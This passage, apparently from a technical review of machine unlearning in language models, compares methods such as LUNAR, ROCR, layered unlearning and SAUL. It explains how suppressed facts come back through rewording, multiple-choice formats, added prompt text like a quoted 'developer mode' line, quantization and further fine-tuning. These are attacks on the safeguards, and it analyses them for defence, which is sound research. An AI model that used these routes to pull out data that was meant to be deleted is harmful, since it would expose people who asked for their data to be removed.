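However, steering weakened equally for original and paraphrased questions. If the cause were a mismatch in wording between the examples and the question, steering should have weakened less for the paraphrased questions. More likely, the model had memorised the original text, which therefore produces the clearest hidden states for those facts. If so, the result is relevant to how forget-set examples should be collected, but it is fairly weak evidence about what users can get by rewording their questions.

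Turani and colleagues also tried vectors from the input layer, where the model hasn't yet combined any words. These vectors needed a higher strength to work. The paper describes them as less precise but robust to changes in wording, though its paraphrase test used layer 4.

The obvious fix is to compute each direction from several wordings of every example. Turani and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because they replaced the original text with paraphrases instead of using both.

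### The case for aiming at refusal

Rewording may be less of a problem for methods such as LUNAR, which move hidden states toward those that already lead the model to say it can't answer. A model declines many different questions, so the states that lead to a refusal may cover a wide region. Ren and colleagues describe the target of such methods as a rejection area. If that area is wide, the correction for a reworded question could be imprecise and still move the hidden state into it.

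Suppose the model refuses whenever the state is within 2 units of the abstaining average, (1, 2). A reworded question at (4, 2) gets 4/5 of Nullify's correction and ends at (2.08, 2.64), about 1.3 units from the average, so the model refuses even though the correction was incomplete. But a question at (2, −3) ends at (1.04, −2.68), 4.7 units away, so the model doesn't refuse. A wide refusal region can make up for an imprecise correction, but not for one that hardly moves the state.

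LUNAR's near-zero scores on paraphrases are consistent with this argument. They are equally consistent with the paraphrases barely changing the hidden states, in which case the width of the refusal region was never tested. Researchers would have to measure the hidden states of the reworded questions to tell these explanations apart. A wide refusal region can also make the model refuse harmless questions.

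### Suppression tied to a type of question

The evidence about question formats is much more direct. Ye and colleagues use the term form-dependent bias for suppression that depends on the form of the training examples, and they divide it into two patterns:

- In cross-task transfer failure, the model stops answering the type of question it trained on but still answers other types. This mainly affects rejection tuning and DPO, which train on question-answer pairs.
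- In unseen-token generalisation failure, training lowers the probability of the answer's usual tokens, but the model can still give the answer through other tokens. After training against "1947", for example, it can still choose option A when option A is 1947.

To separate the second pattern from the first, Ye and colleagues asked the model to spell out its answers. For example, the answer to a question about Stephen King's pseudonym changes from "Bachman" to "B_a_c_h_m_a_n". The fact and the question stay the same, but the model has to produce different tokens. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama-3-8B gave to the correct answer. ROCR is their own method.

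| Method | Ordinary question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Ordinary question, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 53.9 |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 | 30.5 |
| ROCR | 13.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 30.3 | 56.8 |

Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the answers by 42% on ordinary questions but by only 15% when the model had to spell them out, so the method had mostly made particular tokens less likely.

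Rejection tuning lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on the forget set and by 48% on the retain set. The model had learned to decline ordinary questions too, and only a small part of the effect was specific to the people it was supposed to forget. Its scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA hardly changed, but its score on TriviaQA, which requires written answers, fell significantly.

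On Mistral-7B, NPO largely removed the model's ability to spell out answers about anyone. It lowered the probability of spelling out the answers it was meant to remove by 80%, which at first looked like a success, but it also lowered the probability by 72% on the retain set.

### ROCR: redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues reason that questions about a person can be worded in endless ways, but every wording has to make the model recognise the person. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), therefore changes what the model recognises. In their example, the model processes "Stephen King" as if it had read "Donald Trump".

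Like LUNAR, ROCR edits one layer's down-projection matrix. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on five sentences that contain the name. At the name's last token, record the input to the matrix and average it to get k_f. The matrix turns this input into the output v_f.
2. Find the average hidden state for the unwanted name, h_f, and for the replacement name, h_t. The new output should be v_r = v_f + (h_t − h_f).
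3. Change the matrix W so that it maps k_f to v_r and leaves ordinary inputs alone.

For the third step, a projector P deletes the directions that ordinary text uses, as in Nullify. Ye and colleagues estimate those directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, which they need to do only once per model. They then minimise

‖(W + ΔP)k_f − v_r‖² + ‖ΔP‖².

A formula gives the solution without training. For any input k, the change in the matrix's output works out to

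(v_r − v_f) × (Pk_f · k) ÷ (1 + ‖Pk_f‖²).

If k_f is (5, 1) and P deletes the second coordinate, Pk_f is (5, 0) and the original input gets 25/26 of the intended change. An input of (2, 3) gets only 10/26, so ROCR has the same weakness as Nullify if rewording changes the input that much.

ROCR's advantage is that it reads the input at the name. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so text after the name cannot change the state there. For example, adding four options after "Tomas Rehak was born in" leaves the state at "Rehak" unchanged. Text before the name can still change it, but probably less than it changes the state at the end of the prompt, where Nullify computes its correction.

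The results are better than those of the older methods, but they still depend on the form of the question. ROCR lowered the probability by 71% on ordinary questions and 24% on multiple choice. Part of that gap arises because guessing among four options already gives 25%. If 25% is taken as the lowest possible value, ROCR achieved about 38% of the possible drop, but the model still gave the correct option a probability of 54%. The options can't have changed the state at the name, so they must help the model in some other way. They may narrow the choice, or other details in the question may identify the person. One of Ye and colleagues' examples gives King's full date of birth.

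ROCR did little damage to the knowledge the model was meant to keep. On Llama-3-8B, the largest fall on the retain set was 8%, compared with 21% for gradient ascent and 48% for rejection tuning. An edit took 21 seconds on average, while rejection tuning took about 2 minutes and DPO about 40 minutes.

The method has two drawbacks that these scores don't measure. In the paper's illustration, the edited model says that Stephen King was the 45th president. Someone who asked for their data to be deleted may not want a false biography in its place. ROCR also relies on the name. A question about "T. R. Almond" produces a different state from one about "Tomas Rehak", so the developer would presumably need a second edit for the pen name.

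### Suppressing the sentence instead of the fact

Training can also tie suppression to the wording of the answer. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name. The answers all follow much the same pattern, such as "The full name of the author is Tomas Rehak." The paper separates this repeated phrasing, the template, from the name itself and computes

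loss ratio = average loss on template tokens ÷ average loss on name tokens.

Loss here is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. If unlearning lowers the probability of each template token to 0.01 and of each name token to 0.5, the losses are 4.6 and 0.7, and the ratio is about 6.6. The model has become very unlikely to begin the sentence, but it is still quite likely to finish with the name if the sentence has already been started.

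On Llama-2-7B, this ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Yoon and colleagues explain that the same phrasing recurs across examples, so the updates to the template add up, while each name occurs only in its own examples.

They tested the consequences by training the unlearned models further on two kinds of harmless data. One kind contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained the same question, "What is the full name of the author born in…?", about authors in the retain set. In models unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first kind brought back none of the missing names, however long it lasted. Training on the second kind brought them back within a few steps, although that data didn't mention the forgotten authors.

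They fix this by having GPT-4o paraphrase the forget-set questions in various ways before unlearning. The loss ratio then stayed near 1, so training suppressed the names about as much as the phrasing. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, further training brought back none of the names. Unlearning also took fewer steps and so did less damage, and average utility on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31. Both figures are poor, and gradient ascent is especially destructive, so other methods may gain less.

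This is direct evidence that unlearning can suppress phrasing more than facts. Yoon and colleagues mainly tested the repair against further training, so its benefit against reworded questions is an inference. That training used the original question wording, which the varied forget set no longer resembles. Other questions in equally varied wordings would have been a harder test.

### Facts learned in several wordings

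The wording matters when the model learns the fact, too. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented people. Some models saw each fact in one wording, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", and others saw it in three. The paper then applied two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. (The second trains a copy of the model to overfit the unwanted facts and subtracts the resulting change in weights.)

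The models trained on one wording mostly learned that wording. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.95 in the wording it was trained on and 0.47 in a new one. Training on three wordings raised the average for a new wording to 0.68.

Learning from several wordings therefore made the facts easier to bring out with a new wording, and it also seems to have made them easier to unlearn. Wu and colleagues tracked how fast the models lost the unwanted facts and the facts they were supposed to keep, testing them with wordings used in neither fine-tuning nor unlearning. By the paper's count, the models trained on several wordings did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons.

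That count makes the result look stronger than it is. The 48 comparisons are 24 experiments scored in two ways, and one of the scores favours models that knew more at the start. On the other score, which adjusts for this, models trained on several wordings did at least as well in 19 of the 24 experiments, though the differences were often small. On Llama-3-8B, they did worse in three of the six experiments. The pattern probably holds overall, but a developer can't count on it in any one case.

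One plausible explanation is that seeing a fact in several wordings leads the model to store it in a form they all share, so that one change affects every wording. Wu and colleagues don't test this, but they do show that the surrounding text matters. When a fact to forget was in the same biographical paragraph as facts to keep, the models tended to lose both at about the same rate. Rewriting the paragraph as a list of separate sentences made selective unlearning easier in all the experiments that included it.

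These results are relevant to rewording because the test used new wordings, but they apply only to fine-tuned models and to two methods that don't target hidden states. The strategy also requires the developer to prepare the training data before anyone asks for a deletion, which is no longer possible for existing models.

### Topics that a gate doesn't recognise

A method with a gate can fail because the gate doesn't fire, so the intervention never starts. Paraphrasing questions had no visible effect on GUARD-IT, but its gate fired less often when Turani and colleagues added text around the question.

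The encoder turns the whole prompt into one vector, so an added sentence such as "In developer mode, you recall all training data" moves that vector away from the forget-set examples. Suppose a centroid is at (1, 0) and the question alone has the vector (0.71, 0.70), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the added sentence shifts the vector by (0, 0.5), the similarity falls to about 0.51, below the threshold of 0.55, and the model answers.

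A developer could lower the threshold, but then the gate would also catch more harmless questions, as happened when GUARD-IT and ICCU used looser settings. Comparing each sentence with the forget set separately would stop extra text from hiding the question, but each sentence would add another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless sentence had a 1% chance of triggering the gate and the errors were independent, a prompt of 20 harmless sentences would trigger it 18% of the time.

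Better recognition helps with some rewordings. ICCU's multilingual encoder, for example, coped far better with Russian questions than the trained classifier did.

Aliases are harder, because a general-purpose encoder wasn't trained on Rehak's biography and can't link him to his pen name, T. R. Almond. A model that has learned the biography might make that link when instructed not to discuss Rehak, so a prompt could in principle handle aliases better than a similarity gate. The model would also have to follow the instruction, which the small models in earlier tests often didn't. The developer could add aliases to the forget set, but only the ones they think of.

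### Knowledge that stays in the weights

The other causes would matter less if suppression removed the knowledge. Only methods that train the weights could remove it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from attempts to undo the training.

The simplest attempt to recover unlearned content is quantization, which rounds the model's weights. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.34 to 0.31, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.3 and erases the change. Turani and colleagues give this as the reason quantization recovered content that fine-tuning had suppressed in earlier work they cite.

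GUARD-IT avoids the problem by computing its vectors from the quantized model. Its combined score for suppression and utility differed by no more than 0.01 between 4-bit and 8-bit versions in five of six settings, and by 0.07 in the sixth. These results show only that quantization doesn't disable the steering.

Further training is a stronger attack than rewording. Doshi and Stickland restored RMU models' biology scores by training them on ordinary web text. Yoon and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar results. In one, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter book reproduced it after training on generic descriptions of the characters. In another, a model recovered what it had unlearned about business after training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

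Other researchers had concluded that training on text close to the forgotten topic works best for recovering it. When Yoon and colleagues gave every kind of text the same number of training steps and compared the best result from each, most of that advantage disappeared. On the Harry Potter benchmark, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. But they measured recovery by ROUGE-L against the original model's answers, so part of the rise in score could come from the model writing normal sentences again.

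All this shows that the knowledge survived, but a user who can only type questions can't round or retrain the weights. The results make it more plausible that some wording would get the model to reveal a fact, but they don't show that such a wording exists or how hard it would be to find. They matter more directly to companies that let customers fine-tune a model. As Yoon and colleagues point out, such a company can screen training data for mentions of a forbidden topic, but it would be hard to reject harmless questions because of their sentence structure.

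They also found that methods that train a model to refuse, such as DPO, were far more vulnerable to this kind of further training than gradient ascent and similar methods. LUNAR wasn't in that comparison, but it also aims to make the model refuse, so it may have the same weakness.

### Layered Unlearning

Harmless training may undo suppression so easily because the suppression is shallow. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, hypothesise that unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks the knowledge in certain contexts. If one inhibitor blocks the whole forget set, training on any part of the set removes the inhibitor and brings back the rest.

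Their method tries to create several inhibitors. Suppose a developer divides the forget set into three groups of authors, A, B and C:

1. The model unlearns A, with B and C in the retain set.
2. It unlearns A and B, with C in the retain set.
3. It unlearns all three.

The first stage has to block A without blocking B or C, so it should create an inhibitor for A alone. The later stages may add one inhibitor for A and B and another for all three. If an attacker then trains the model on B, the two inhibitors that cover B disappear. C comes back, but the first inhibitor still blocks A.

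A toy classifier behaved this way. Retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning of both groups, but only to 30% after Layered Unlearning. Retraining on A still brought accuracy on B back to 96%, so the protection worked in only one direction. In a tiny transformer, it worked in both directions. Retraining on one group raised accuracy on the other by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.43 after ordinary unlearning.

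Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, using RMU to unlearn at each stage. Again, retraining on a later group restored less of the earlier groups than retraining on an earlier group restored of the later ones. Training on raw text about a group was a stronger attack than training on multiple-choice questions, and raised recovered accuracy by a further 10% on average when the attacker used later groups to recover earlier ones. The method protects much less against an attacker who has text about the first group, so the order of the groups matters, and the developer has to choose it in advance.

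The hypothesis predicts the one-way pattern, so the pattern is decent evidence for it, though the experiments on Zephyr-7B don't locate an inhibitor inside the model. If inhibitors depend on context, a reworded question might not activate one, which would explain why a model can refuse a question and then answer it as multiple choice. But this explanation is inferred from results about further training. Also, several inhibitors that all respond to the same wording would protect no better against a new wording than a single one.

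### SAUL's flatter optimum

SAUL takes a different approach to making suppression harder to undo. Choi and colleagues start by setting a target for the forget loss, which is high when the model gives the forget-set answers a low probability. Training keeps the retain loss as low as possible while the forget loss stays at or above the target. A weight λ controls how hard the method pushes on the forget set, and after each step it becomes

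new λ = max(0, λ + μ × (target − forget loss)),

where μ sets how fast it reacts. With a target of 3, μ at 0.5 and λ starting at 0, a forget loss of 1 raises λ to 1. If the loss then reaches 4, λ falls to 0.5 and, a step later, to 0. The method then stops pushing and only trains on the retain set. If the forget loss drops below the target again, λ rises and the pushing resumes. SAUL also keeps separate running statistics for its two kinds of updates, as Dual AdamW does.

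The flatter optimum comes from a second idea. SAUL looks for the small change to the weights, δ, that would do most to bring the forgotten answers back, and uses the loss at that point:

forget loss = minimum of L(θ + δ) over all δ no longer than ρ.

Here θ is the model's weights and ρ is the largest change considered. Suppose two versions of the model both have a forget loss of 4. In one, a small change to the weights lowers it to 1, and in the other, a change of the same size lowers it only to 3.5. SAUL steers training toward the second, where the loss is flatter. For the retain set, it keeps the loss low even after the most harmful small change. In practice, it approximates each change with a single gradient step.

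The aim is suppression that survives small changes to the weights. Rewording a question changes only the input, and Choi and colleagues say that robustness to weight changes doesn't by itself imply resistance to attacks through the prompt.

Their own results support that caution. On paraphrased TOFU questions, a GPT judge found that the model gave the forgotten answer 1.5% of the time with the full method and 1.0% without the flatness step. ROUGE-L was 0.13 with the step and 0.03 without it. On the original questions, the step raised the combined score on everything else from 66.0 to 72.8, mostly because the model kept more of its knowledge about real authors. In this test, the flatness step helped preserve other knowledge but gave no measurable protection against paraphrases. A version with neither the flatness step nor the target gave the forgotten answer only 0.5% of the time, but it scored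 49.0 on other paraphrased questions, against 62.9 for the full method.
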